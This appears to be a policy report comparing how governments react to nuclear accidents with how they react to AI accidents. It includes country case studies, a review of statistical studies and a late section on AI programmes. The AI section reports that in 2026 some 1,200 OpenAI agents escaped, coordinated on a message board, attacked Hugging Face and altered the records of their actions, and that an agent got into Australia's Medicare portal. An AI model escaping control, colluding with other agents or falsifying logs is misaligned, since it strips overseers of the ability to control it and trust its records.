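In the undergraduate thesis *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, Mattsson (2014) asks why the same accident derails some countries' plans and not others'. He compares France, West Germany and Japan, and then South Korea, Spain and Ukraine. Mattsson concludes that a state is less likely to reverse course if it worries about imported energy and has a centralised government. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but South Korea fits this one well.

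South Korea has almost no oil or gas. Its first commercial reactor started in 1978, under an authoritarian government that owned the electricity company. In 1987, a year after Chernobyl, the company signed a contract with the American firm Combustion Engineering for two reactors and the knowledge to build more. Orders in the United States and much of Europe had largely stopped by then, which probably made suppliers more willing to share their designs. If so, accidents elsewhere helped South Korea create its own nuclear industry.

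After Fukushima the South Korean government set up a separate safety regulator and ordered better protection against floods and power cuts, but it kept building reactors. In 2017, six years after the accident, the new president, Moon Jae-in, cited it when he promised to phase out nuclear power by gradually closing the country's plants and building no more. Moon let a panel of 471 citizens decide whether to finish two reactors already under construction, and nearly 60 per cent voted to finish them. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned the phase-out in 2022. In January 2026 the government of President Lee Jae Myung, who belongs to Moon's party, confirmed a plan for two more large reactors.

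On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of all existing ones. It did not cancel the more than two dozen reactors under construction. Approvals resumed in October 2012, on condition that new plants met stricter safety standards and, for the time being, were built on the coast. China had other sources of power, mainly coal, but coal was heavily polluting the air in its cities.

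China's central government could restart the nuclear programme without a vote or a lawsuit. Local resistance mattered mostly inland, where officials in one county publicly opposed a planned plant across the provincial border. China approved no reactors for ordinary commercial use from 2016 to 2018, a longer gap than the one after Fukushima, as electricity demand grew more slowly and new designs ran late. Since then it has become the world's busiest builder of reactors, approving ten or eleven each year from 2022 to 2025.

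The United Arab Emirates had no reactors when the Fukushima accident happened. It had chosen a South Korean consortium to build four in December 2009, and construction began in July 2012, sixteen months after the accident. Although the country is rich in oil and gas, the Kleinman Center suggests that it wanted to diversify its energy supply, and any gas that its power stations did not burn would be available for export or industry.

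The rulers of the Emirates faced no election or referendum on their nuclear plant. A tsunami like Japan's was also very unlikely in the shallow Gulf. Their new regulator had the plant's owner review the lessons of Fukushima before it granted a construction licence, and the owner strengthened the defences against flooding and loss of power. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in September 2024, and the plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

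### Austria: a stop with no accident

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and never switched it on. According to Kirchhof's collection, the first protests came in 1969, when doctors warned about radiation. Construction began in 1972. A national movement grew out of resistance in Upper Austria to a second planned plant, and gained strength in 1975 from the successful occupation of a building site at Wyhl, in West Germany. The government held a series of public debates in Austrian cities, but opponents dominated them.

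The conservative opposition supported nuclear power in principle but had safety objections to starting this plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, therefore called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Only 64 per cent of voters took part, against more than 90 per cent in general elections, so many of Kreisky's supporters probably stayed at home. Some conservatives who supported nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. In the western state of Vorarlberg, where people had been fighting a planned Swiss plant across the border, 84 per cent voted no.

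Kreisky did not resign. A month later parliament unanimously banned generating electricity from nuclear fission. Austria could manage without the plant because it had large hydroelectric dams and could burn more fossil fuel.

The Three Mile Island accident happened less than five months after Austria voted against opening its nuclear plant. Had Chancellor Kreisky held the referendum the following spring, historians would probably have blamed the accident for the result. The accident did make the ban harder to lift. Supporters of the plant kept trying to overturn it, and their last serious attempt failed in 1985, a year before Chernobyl. Denmark also ruled out nuclear power in 1985, after a decade of public debate that began with the oil crisis.

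### Italy: two referendums

Italy's programme was in trouble before 1986. One experimental reactor had cost 1.56 trillion lire and was only 70 per cent complete. In 1982 a commission studied another, intended as the first of a national design, and concluded that it had no commercial future. Protests against American nuclear missiles in the early 1980s had also brought together peace campaigners and local opponents of power stations, according to the chapter on Italy in Kirchhof's collection.

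Chernobyl's fallout reached Italy, and the government briefly banned the sale of leafy vegetables. In November 1987 about four in five voters supported three proposals that made it harder to build nuclear plants. The proposals did not require the state to close existing plants. That decision came from the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, who dropped their support for nuclear power around the time of the vote. The state shut its last two working plants and abandoned a third that was nearly complete. Italy burned more gas and imported electricity, much of it from French reactors. Because it was closing its plants, it had less need than its neighbours to make them safer.

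In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called the earlier referendum a mistake and proposed ten new reactors. After Fukushima it suspended the plan, hoping to avoid another vote, but the referendum went ahead in June 2011 and more than 90 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Italian law lets half a million citizens demand a referendum to repeal a law, so opponents of nuclear power could force a vote in Italy but not in France.

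In October 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill to allow nuclear power in Italy again. The bill's supporters argue that it covers newer and smaller reactors than the ones voters rejected.

### Sweden: a retreat that kept being postponed

Sweden has large rivers but no significant coal, oil or gas. In the 1950s and 1960s its biggest conservation society asked for nuclear power to be built faster so that the last wild rivers would not be dammed. Opinion changed after 1972, when the physicist Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate, began to warn about safety and waste. In 1976 the Social Democrats lost power for the first time in forty years, partly because of their nuclear policy.

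When the Three Mile Island accident happened, Swedish campaigners were collecting signatures for a nuclear referendum that the main parties opposed. A week later Olof Palme, the Social Democrats' leader, agreed to one. The campaigners expected a choice between closing the plants and building more, but their opponents offered two nearly identical options that promised a phase-out at some distant date. In March 1980 these together won 58 per cent of the vote, while 38.7 per cent voted to close the plants within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the final date. Before then Sweden started six more reactors, and its nuclear output had tripled by 1985.

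Chernobyl spread more fallout over parts of Sweden than over most of western Europe, but a government commission found no reason to change its view of the risks at Swedish plants, which already had or were about to receive filters like the French ones. Parliament decided that reactor closures would begin in the mid-1990s, and the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision "irreversible". Industry and trade unions feared for jobs in the factories that used cheap electricity. They won the argument within the Social Democratic Party, a trade union leader replaced Dahl, and in 1991 parliament dropped the closure dates.

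Only one Swedish plant closed for political reasons. Barsebäck stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, and Denmark had complained about it for decades. Its two reactors shut in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, the year Sweden was supposed to end nuclear power, the other ten reactors were still running, and after upgrades they could generate more electricity than all twelve did in 1985. Parliament voted that year to allow replacements. Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because electricity prices were too low to cover the cost of running and improving them. Parliament removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors in 2023, and in 2025 it approved state loans for new ones.

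### Germany: a federal state and a party system that changed

West Germany had coal, and its electricity companies had at first preferred it to reactors. Opponents could also act through the states, which shared responsibility for licensing with the federal government. At Kalkar, the government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to let a finished experimental reactor start. The state had refused before Chernobyl, but the accident made the federal government, which faced an election in 1987, reluctant to confront it. The project cost seven billion marks, fourteen times the first estimate, and the site later became an amusement park.

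No ordinary power station in West Germany closed because of Chernobyl. The Brokdorf plant, where some of the most violent protests had taken place, started up in 1986, the year of the accident. The accident had more effect on the political parties. The Greens had entered the national parliament in 1983, and the Social Democrats, who had once promoted nuclear power, were already turning against it. When the two parties formed a government in 1998, they agreed to close all the plants over roughly the next twenty years.

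Angela Merkel's conservative-liberal government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants in 2010. The Fukushima accident happened a few months later. Merkel, a physicist, said it had changed her mind because even a country as technically advanced as Japan had failed to control the risks. Germany's reactor safety commission had found its plants fairly robust, so the engineering evidence did not force her decision. She also faced an imminent state election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party lost to the Greens and Social Democrats anyway. The government shut eight reactors permanently and restored an end date of 2022 for the others.

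The earlier law would have closed the last plants at about the same time. Fukushima therefore led Germany to bring eight closures forward and cancel an extension less than a year old, but the phase-out predated the accident. Germany relied on wind and solar power, coal and Russian gas instead. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running only until April 2023. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but his government has not tried to reopen the plants, which their owners are dismantling.

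### Japan: an accident at home

Japan depended on imported fuel as much as France did, and its politicians had supported nuclear power for just as long. But the Fukushima accident happened in Japan. People had lost their homes, and ministers couldn't blame a foreign design or a careless foreign operator. Reactors had produced more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the accident, but by September 2013 all of them had stopped. Japan imported more gas, oil and coal, at great cost.

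In 2012 Japan's government aimed to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but it lost an election that December to the Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted to restart the plants. A new, independent regulator wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, and the first reactor to meet them started in August 2015. Restarts have been slow because companies in practice need the consent of local leaders, and courts have sometimes ordered reactors to stop. In January 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the accident. That brought the total to fifteen of the 54 reactors Japan had before 2011.

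Ukraine also returned to nuclear power after an accident at home. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, when the newly independent country was severely short of energy. The last of the surviving reactors at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

### How long the effects lasted

The table gives the time between a decision that followed an accident and the first official move to undo it.

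| Country | Decision after the accident | First move to undo it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Stopped approving reactors, 2011 | Approvals resumed, 2012 | 19 months |
| Sweden | Set dates for the first closures, 1988 | Parliament dropped the dates, 1991 | 3 years |
| Japan | Shut its reactors after Fukushima, 2011 | First lasting restart, 2015 | 4 years |
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power, 1987 | Government plan for ten reactors, 2008 | 21 years |
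| Italy | Voted against it again, 2011 | Government bill, 2025 | 14 years |
| Switzerland | Decided to build no more, 2011 | Government proposal to lift the ban, 2025 | 14 years |
| Germany | Restored the phase-out, 2011 | None by late 2026 | 15 years so far |

The gaps are short in countries where the government or parliament could reverse its decision on its own. They are long in Italy and Switzerland, where voters decide such questions directly, and in Germany, where closing the plants made the decision very hard to undo.

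Several of the reversals followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when gas became scarce and expensive and governments also needed low-carbon electricity. Fading memories of accidents therefore don't fully explain the timing. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, without any recent accident, and repealed it in May 2025. Taiwan closed its last reactor that same month. In an August referendum, most Taiwanese who voted wanted to restart it, but too few voted yes for the measure to pass.

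Nuclear projects also ended for economic reasons. American companies began cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and building costs were rising. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The owner now plans to reopen it in 2027 to supply power for Microsoft's data centres.

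Reversing a nuclear phase-out does not by itself restore the industry. No European country that has reversed one has yet finished a new reactor as a result, and France, which never had a full phase-out, took seventeen years to build its latest reactor. Even a short break in construction can therefore affect a country's electricity supply for decades after the politics have changed.

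## Nuclear power: what the statistics show about motives and accidents

In any one country, several possible causes of a nuclear programme are present at once. France in 1974 had expensive oil, a nuclear industry it was proud of and a government that opponents could rarely stop. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing many countries over several decades. They broadly agree that countries build reactors when they need more energy and have little of their own. They disagree about whether accidents abroad stop countries from building reactors, partly because they measure different stages of the process.

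### Energy needs, imports and weapons

*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012) applies logistic regression to records of nuclear plant construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds that a country will build a plant, holding the other factors constant. The factors include economic development, nuclear weapons, membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, access to suppliers, accidents and energy security, which reflects how much of its energy a country imports. A minister can't adjust import figures to win a budget, which gives them an advantage over the speeches that Sagan distrusted.

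Richer countries and countries that imported more of their energy were more likely to build nuclear reactors. Fuhrmann found no link between building reactors and either nuclear weapons or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concluded that governments wanted civilian reactors to meet growing energy needs rather than to help make bombs.

The conclusion about weapons has a gap because the data begin in 1965, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all built reactors. Those early programmes had the closest ties to weapons. A state can also want nuclear weapons before it has them. France's atomic energy commission, for example, wanted plutonium before the country had a bomb.

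Fuhrmann also found that major accidents made states substantially less likely to build nuclear plants, especially democracies and states that had not previously invested in nuclear power. Writing just after Fukushima, Fuhrmann therefore expected construction to continue mainly in countries that already had a nuclear industry, and thought a worldwide revival unlikely.

China fits the forecast well, with 61 reactors by April 2026 and nearly 40 more under construction (Fortune, 2026). The forecast fits newcomers badly, because the United Arab Emirates, Belarus, Bangladesh and Turkey all began building their first reactors between 2012 and 2018. In the 35 years before that, only Romania, China and Pakistan had begun a first sizeable reactor. Newcomers did not become rarer after Fukushima, though the accident may have discouraged other countries that would have joined them.

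### Which countries connected a first reactor

Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, looked only at how countries start using nuclear power. They chose 79 countries that had shown interest in it and had an electricity grid large enough for a reactor. This avoids a problem with larger samples, which include countries too small ever to have used one.

The study uses event history analysis, following each country year by year until it connects its first sizeable commercial reactor to the grid. Each year a country is followed counts as a separate observation, and the country leaves the data once it has connected a reactor. Countries that never do so stay in, because their years without a reactor are also evidence. The study covers 1950 to 2018 and has about 3,700 observations, but only 30 countries connected a first reactor in that time.

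The researchers then estimated how a country's circumstances changed its odds of connecting a first reactor in a given year.

| Circumstance | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Electricity demand growing by more than 2 terawatt-hours a year | More than ten times higher |
| More than a quarter of the fuel for electricity imported | About three times higher |
| A larger economy (by one standard deviation, a usual measure of spread) | About twice as high |
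| Foreign policy closer to that of the United States (by one standard deviation) | About half as high again |
| A more liberalised electricity market (by one standard deviation) | About half as high |

A tenfold rise in the odds still leaves the event unlikely in any single year. For example, it would raise a 0.5 per cent chance to just under 5 per cent. The measure of demand growth also favours large countries, since an increase of 2 terawatt-hours is small for Germany and huge for Jordan.

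Access to suppliers also mattered. The odds of introducing nuclear power were more than four times as high for members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and of COMECON, the Soviet-led trade bloc, as for other countries. Before 1998, six countries supplied the equipment for nearly all the others' first reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly supplied their own allies, and the Soviets helped several smaller countries that might not have managed alone.

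Brutschin and colleagues conclude that nuclear power stopped spreading because it ran out of suitable countries. By the early 1990s nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing demand already had a reactor. The exceptions were mostly countries with plentiful fossil fuels, such as Australia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, according to IIIEE, an institute at Lund University. Between 1991 and 2010 only China, Romania and Pakistan connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid.

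They also conclude that accidents played only a minor role, but their figures are too uncertain to rule out a major one. In the year of an accident and the two years after it, a country's odds of connecting a first reactor were about 60 per cent lower than usual, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 90 per cent to a rise of about 50 per cent.

Estimating each accident's effect separately doesn't help, because so few countries connected a first reactor. None did between 1986 and 1988, so the model can't produce an estimate for Chernobyl. The estimate for Fukushima is positive, but it depends on a single country, Iran, which connected its first reactor in 2013. Iran had begun building that reactor in 1975, so Fukushima did not encourage it to start.

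Their finding on weapons depends on which event they count. In a simple model, countries pursuing nuclear weapons had about five times the odds of connecting a first reactor. The link almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the economy, demand and imports, so they suggest that large economies tend to pursue both weapons and nuclear power. But when they counted the start of construction, countries pursuing weapons still had about seven times the odds of starting after the same adjustments. They also cite Neumann and colleagues (2020), who found that having warheads made a country almost four times as likely to operate nuclear plants. Wanting a bomb may therefore have helped some countries to begin a nuclear programme, even if energy needs explain more of the building overall.

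### New construction after an accident

Countries that already have reactors can respond to an accident by not starting any more. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei 2013, published in a journal in 2014) studied this in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, using the capacity of the reactors each country began building each year. It controlled for the country's energy use and the capacity it had started building the year before.

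Earlier researchers had assumed that an accident affected every country for the same length of time. Csereklyei let the effect vary, running 30,504 versions of the equation for each country and keeping the one that fitted best. The study covered the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a less famous one at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969.

Three Mile Island had no measurable effect on new construction worldwide, though construction in the United States fell sharply and stayed low. Chernobyl reduced new construction worldwide. Csereklyei's estimate of the effect is −0.82, which corresponds to a fall of 56 per cent because the equation uses logarithms. Csereklyei mistakenly interprets it to mean that countries would have started 82 per cent more capacity each year without the accident. Even the correct percentage is hard to interpret, since in most years most countries start nothing.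 If every start were a single reactor of 1,000 megawatts, the estimate would mean that Chernobyl lowered a country's chance of starting one in a given year by about 12 percentage points.

The estimated effect shrinks to −0.54, or about 8 percentage points on the same assumption, when Csereklyei allows for a steady decline in construction over time. In a conference presentation of the work, Csereklyei (2014) used a more cautious test and found a 6 per cent probability of getting a result this strong by chance if Chernobyl had no effect, whereas researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The evidence for an effect is therefore moderate.

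Choosing the best-fitting length also makes the effect look more certain than it is, because when a researcher tries thousands of combinations, some will fit well by luck. A few of the country results are plainly wrong, as Csereklyei acknowledges. In the model, for example, the accident at Lucens held back construction in China until 2004, and Three Mile Island caused Finland's long pause in building, although the paper reports that Finland halted construction after Chernobyl.

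In the model, Chernobyl's effect ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, but lasted until the end of the data in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. Mexico and South Africa are far from Ukraine, and any country that happened to finish its building programme in the mid-1980s would show the same pattern. Csereklyei found no relationship between how long the effect lasted and a capital's distance from the accident, and suggests that France may have stopped building because it already had enough reactors.

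The more reliable finding is that countries that had recently started building reactors tended to start building more. Csereklyei calls this "lock-in" and suggests that it reflects the cost of training staff and building a suitable grid. Political support from companies and officials who depend on the programme would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more. The study also confirmed that countries built more when they used more energy and depended more on imports, while interest rates, inflation and economic growth had no clear effect.

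### Reactors already under way

An accident could also slow work on reactors that a country has already started building. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang counted the reactors operating in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. After the accident, the average country's fleet grew by 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year. The reduction in growth was 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in democracies and at most 0.3 in other countries, where one version of the calculation showed no reduction.

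In 1985 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, or about 20 each, while the other countries in the study had fewer than four each. The same percentage slowdown would therefore have produced a much larger fall in democracies, so the difference doesn't prove that democratic governments reacted more strongly.

A bigger problem is that reactors take so long to build that most of those connected just after 1986 had been under construction for years. South Africa's first took eight years and Hungary's nine. In the United States, nuclear output more than doubled by 1990 as plants approved before 1977 began to operate, according to AEI's *Can America build nuclear again?*. Construction starts worldwide had already begun to fall in 1977, so fewer new reactors would have opened in the late 1980s even if Chernobyl had never happened.

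Delays to unfinished reactors could explain an immediate effect. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributed the slowdown to longer construction times in democracies. Regulators often change the rules while a plant is under construction, which forces its owner to redo work. But Brutschin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Csereklyei and others that found no sign that accidents delayed construction. The two results conflict, and neither is conclusive.

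Makarin and colleagues have better evidence on what happened inside two democracies. They compared how members of the US Congress voted on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These results suggest that an accident abroad gives a programme's rivals at home a better argument, although donors may also have chosen politicians who were already changing their minds.

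The slowdown also led electricity companies to keep old reactors running longer to meet demand, and Makarin and colleagues found that older plants were more likely to have accidents. A country that builds fewer reactors after an accident can therefore end up with more dangerous ones than it might have had.

### Why the studies disagree about accidents

The studies seem to contradict one another partly because they are about different decisions.

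| Study | What it counts | Countries and period | Finding on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Plant construction | 129, 1965–2000 | Construction much less likely, especially in democracies and newcomers |
| Brutschin and colleagues | Connection of a first reactor | 79, 1950–2018 | Too uncertain to tell |
| Csereklyei | Capacity of new construction starts | 31, 1965–2009 | Fewer starts after Chernobyl, no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island |
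| Makarin and colleagues | Growth in operating reactors | 34, 1950s to 2010s | Slower growth after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies |

A government that has never built a reactor loses little by dropping the idea. One that already has an industry must disappoint its engineers if it stops ordering reactors, and one with a half-built plant loses the money it has spent. An accident should therefore deter newcomers most and governments with unfinished plants least. Fuhrmann's results are consistent with the prediction about newcomers. Brutschin and colleagues do not confirm it, but their evidence is too thin to rule it out. The evidence on unfinished plants conflicts.

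The studies also differ in how long they assume an accident's effect lasts. A three-year window misses cases where a government quietly drops plans that would have led to a reactor being connected ten years later. Counting every year after 1986 attributes the effects of other changes to Chernobyl, including cheaper oil and the growth of gas-fired power.

Slower growth in electricity demand is the most important of these other changes. Suppose a country uses 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and its demand grows by 7 per cent. It needs another 7 terawatt-hours each year, which is roughly what one large reactor produces. If growth drops to 2 per cent, it needs a new reactor only every three or four years. Now suppose an accident happens abroad soon after the slowdown. A researcher who compares construction before and after the accident would find a fall of about 70 per cent and might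 blame the accident, even if it had not affected any decision to build.

Demand for electricity grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year in the 1960s and slowed sharply after the first oil crisis in the 1970s. Electricity companies took several years to notice and cut their orders, so the cuts overlapped with Three Mile Island and, in countries where companies reacted more slowly, with Chernobyl. Slowing demand and accidents can also work together, since a company with too many plants on order may welcome an accident as a reason to cancel some.

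Controlling for demand helps only if the researcher measures it well. Csereklyei used each country's total energy use, which includes petrol and heating fuel and is a poor guide to how fast electricity demand was growing. The estimated Chernobyl effect may therefore still include some of the effect of slowing electricity demand. Brutschin and colleagues used growth in electricity demand, which is a better measure, and found it to be one of their strongest predictors.

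The evidence on motives is firmer. Several studies using different samples and methods link nuclear power to dependence on imported energy. None of them measures prestige convincingly, and Brutschin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the role of ideology. The statistics therefore can't show that prestige was unimportant in France or anywhere else.

### What a study of AI programmes would need

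A similar study of AI would need to identify the governments that had not built anything. The CNAS index leaves them out, so relying on it alone would be like studying nuclear power without Austria and Australia. The study would also need a record of cancellations and dates for each stage of a project, from the first budget to the first working machine.

A similar statistical study of AI programmes would need measures of motive that don't come from speeches. A researcher could use the share of a country's AI services that comes from American companies to measure fear of being cut off, and perhaps the number of domestic firms receiving public contracts to measure industrial interest. Prestige would be as hard to measure as it is for nuclear power.

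A researcher could separate the effect of the 2026 accidents from that of the June cut-off only by comparing countries. A government that depended heavily on American models had more to fear from the cut-off, and one that planned a frontier model had more reason to worry about accidents. If the accidents mattered, then among countries similarly dependent on American suppliers, frontier programmes should have slowed more than modest ones. This test would work only if enough countries planned frontier models, and few did.

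Researchers also need enough projects to distinguish a real change from chance. If launches were independent of one another, they would have to fall from 41 in the first half of 2026 to about 25 in the second half before a researcher could be reasonably confident that something had changed. Governments often announce projects in groups, around summits and budgets, so the fall would probably have to be larger. A count would also miss a government that kept its project but halved its funding.

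The researcher would have to choose in advance how long an accident's effect might last, rather than pick whichever period fits best. The study would also need to allow for the price and supply of chips and for the general level of investment in AI. If private investment fell in 2027, governments might cut their programmes too, and a researcher could wrongly blame the accidents of the previous summer. Finally, enough cases would need time to accumulate. The 30 first reactors in the study by Brutschin and colleagues were connected over nearly six decades, and even they were too few to show the effect of an accident.

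## Where the comparison with nuclear power holds and where it fails

Nuclear power is the best guide to how governments react to accidents abroad until AI programmes have a longer record of their own. But AI differs from nuclear power in ways that could make governments either more or less likely to hold back after an accident.

### What the two technologies share

| Likeness | Nuclear power | AI | Effect on restraint after an accident abroad |
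|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Before 1998, six countries equipped nearly all the others' first reactors | American and Chinese firms make the frontier models | Less if buyers fear a cut-off, more if suppliers insist on safety |
| Fear of dependence | Imported oil and coal | Foreign models and chips | Less |
| Civil and military uses | Some reactors make plutonium for bombs | A model that finds software flaws can help defenders or attackers | Less |
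| National pride | The French press compared reactors to the Eiffel Tower | Governments launch models at summits | Less |
| The state promotes and regulates | One American agency did both until 1974 | Some ministries fund AI and also oversee it | Less |

The small number of suppliers is the only part of the comparison that could favour restraint, and AI has even fewer suppliers than nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The countries where those companies are based could therefore attach safety conditions to chips more easily than reactor exporters could to reactors. So far, though, this concentration has mostly made buyers fear being cut off.

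Some governments promote AI and oversee its safety through the same body, as some once did with nuclear power. Until Congress broke it up in 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and judged its safety. In Japan before Fukushima, the safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted reactors. Today the European Commission funds AI gigafactories and enforces the EU's AI law, and Britain's science ministry runs both the Sovereign AI fund and the AI Security Institute. Officials with both duties have a reason to play down what an accident abroad implies for their own projects.

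### Neighbours, and the opposition to data centres

A reactor stays in one place, and the people living nearby bear much of the risk. In 1962 Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, applied to build a large nuclear plant in Queens. Pope's *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* recounts how residents and politicians quickly organised against it. Even David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, testified that he "would not dream of living" in Queens if the company built the plant. The company withdrew its application in less than a year, and the industry turned to remote sites.

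People who live near a nuclear plant can organise against it, but the people whom a national AI programme might endanger are scattered and can't easily do so. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, belonged to a company in California. A government therefore faces less pressure at home to stop its AI programme, though it may face more from abroad. Denmark complained about Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant because it was nearby, but an escaped model can reach any country that is online, so every government has a similar reason to complain.

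Opposition to data centres is the closest parallel in AI to the protests at reactor sites, and it is growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an August 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found that American opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 points in four months. The opposition came from both parties, and young adults were especially worried. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article that opposes them.

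But people near reactors feared an accident, while people near data centres tend to worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. An escaped model would harm them no more than anyone else, so an AI accident gives them little extra reason to protest. Most of the period the survey covers probably came before OpenAI's admission in July, so the accidents are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

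Local opposition could still restrain sovereign AI programmes, perhaps more than commercial ones. A company that can't build in one country can build in another and serve the same customers over the internet, but that option doesn't help a government that wants computing power on its own soil.

### Speed, copies and private money

Reactors take so long to build that opponents have time to act. Pope describes how protests led to stricter rules, which raised costs and delayed projects, and the delays brought more protests. In an extreme case, Tennessee's Watts Bar 2 started up 43 years after construction began. By contrast, South Korea's A.X K1 model took 73 days to train. A developer can finish a model before a parliament has held its first hearing, which makes restraint less likely. Data centres take longer to build, so opponents have a better chance of stopping them.

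A short project is also cheap to abandon, because the government has little money tied up in a half-finished model. China stopped approving reactors for 19 months after Fukushima and lost little. Whether a government could pause an AI programme as easily depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. The cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.4 times a year, so a government that wanted to catch up after a 19-month pause would have to spend roughly four times as much. A government content with older capability would gain from waiting, because the compute needed to match a given model would have fallen by about four-fifths.

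Copying makes a complete phase-out of AI almost impossible. Germany could close its reactors for good, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most restrictions. But copying also makes it easier to give up a national training programme, because a government can still use the models it has downloaded.

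Private companies lead AI, while governments had more control over nuclear power. Even in the United States, where private firms ran the power stations, the federal government at first owned the nuclear fuel, and in 1957 Congress capped what the firms would have to pay after an accident. AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without such a cap. When their models cause accidents, a minister can blame the companies and regulate them without questioning the state's own programme.

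Investors may be harder to reassure than ministers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier companies commercially fragile because they have borrowed far more than they earn. American electricity companies began cancelling reactors for financial reasons before Three Mile Island, and if investors lost confidence in AI, that could likewise slow building sooner than any law.

### Small harms and large ones

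The Chernobyl accident forced 135,000 people to leave their homes, according to Pope, and left an abandoned town that anyone can see in photographs. By contrast, the AI accidents of 2026 exposed some data and embarrassed several companies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed an appeal for stricter containment of AI, called them relatively minor, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. The limited harm from these accidents is probably the main reason governments have shown so little restraint.

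Robert Trager of Oxford University judges the accidents by what the models showed they could do. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) writes that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped, found one another and took over part of the company's systems. They used a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face, then altered the records of what they had done.

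Many people also judged reactors by what might have happened. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the accident at Three Mile Island exposed the two million people in the area to an average of about 0.01 millisieverts of extra radiation, roughly 1 per cent of what they get from nature in a year. The institute, which favours nuclear power, argues that the public greatly overestimates the danger and that coal kills more people. It blames this fear, along with cheap gas and market reforms, for a fall in new reactors from 409 in the 32 years before Chernobyl to 194 in the three decades after. However, construction starts had been falling since 1977.

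The harm from the 2026 accidents was closer to that of Three Mile Island than to that of Chernobyl. Three Mile Island did not measurably slow construction abroad, so other governments' decision to keep building AI in 2026 is roughly what we would expect from the nuclear record. That decision is much weaker evidence of how they would react to an AI accident that killed people.

### Whether frontier AI has a substitute

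Austria and Italy could give up nuclear power because they had other ways to make or buy electricity. Cheap natural gas later made it easier for many countries to stop ordering reactors. If nothing can replace frontier AI, states that forgo it will lose much more.

The case that AI has no substitute rests on how widely it is used. Lee Kwang-hyung, former president of the South Korean university KAIST, argues in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that AI affects industry, science and defence together, so a country that falls behind could lose far more than one industry. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a state without advanced models would become less productive and easier to attack. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, businesses that had built it into their work had to stop mid-task.

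However, a country that loses access to the best models can fall back on older or open-weight ones, or buy from another supplier. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries and that being able to switch providers matters more.

The disagreement is largely about how much a lag of a few months matters, which depends on the task. For most dependent states, a foreign model is a workable substitute for a national one, much as French electricity was for Italy's own reactors. But many of those states are building their own models because they no longer trust the foreign supply. Fear of being cut off makes states less likely to hold back, even where a substitute exists.

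### What governments and operators agreed after Chernobyl

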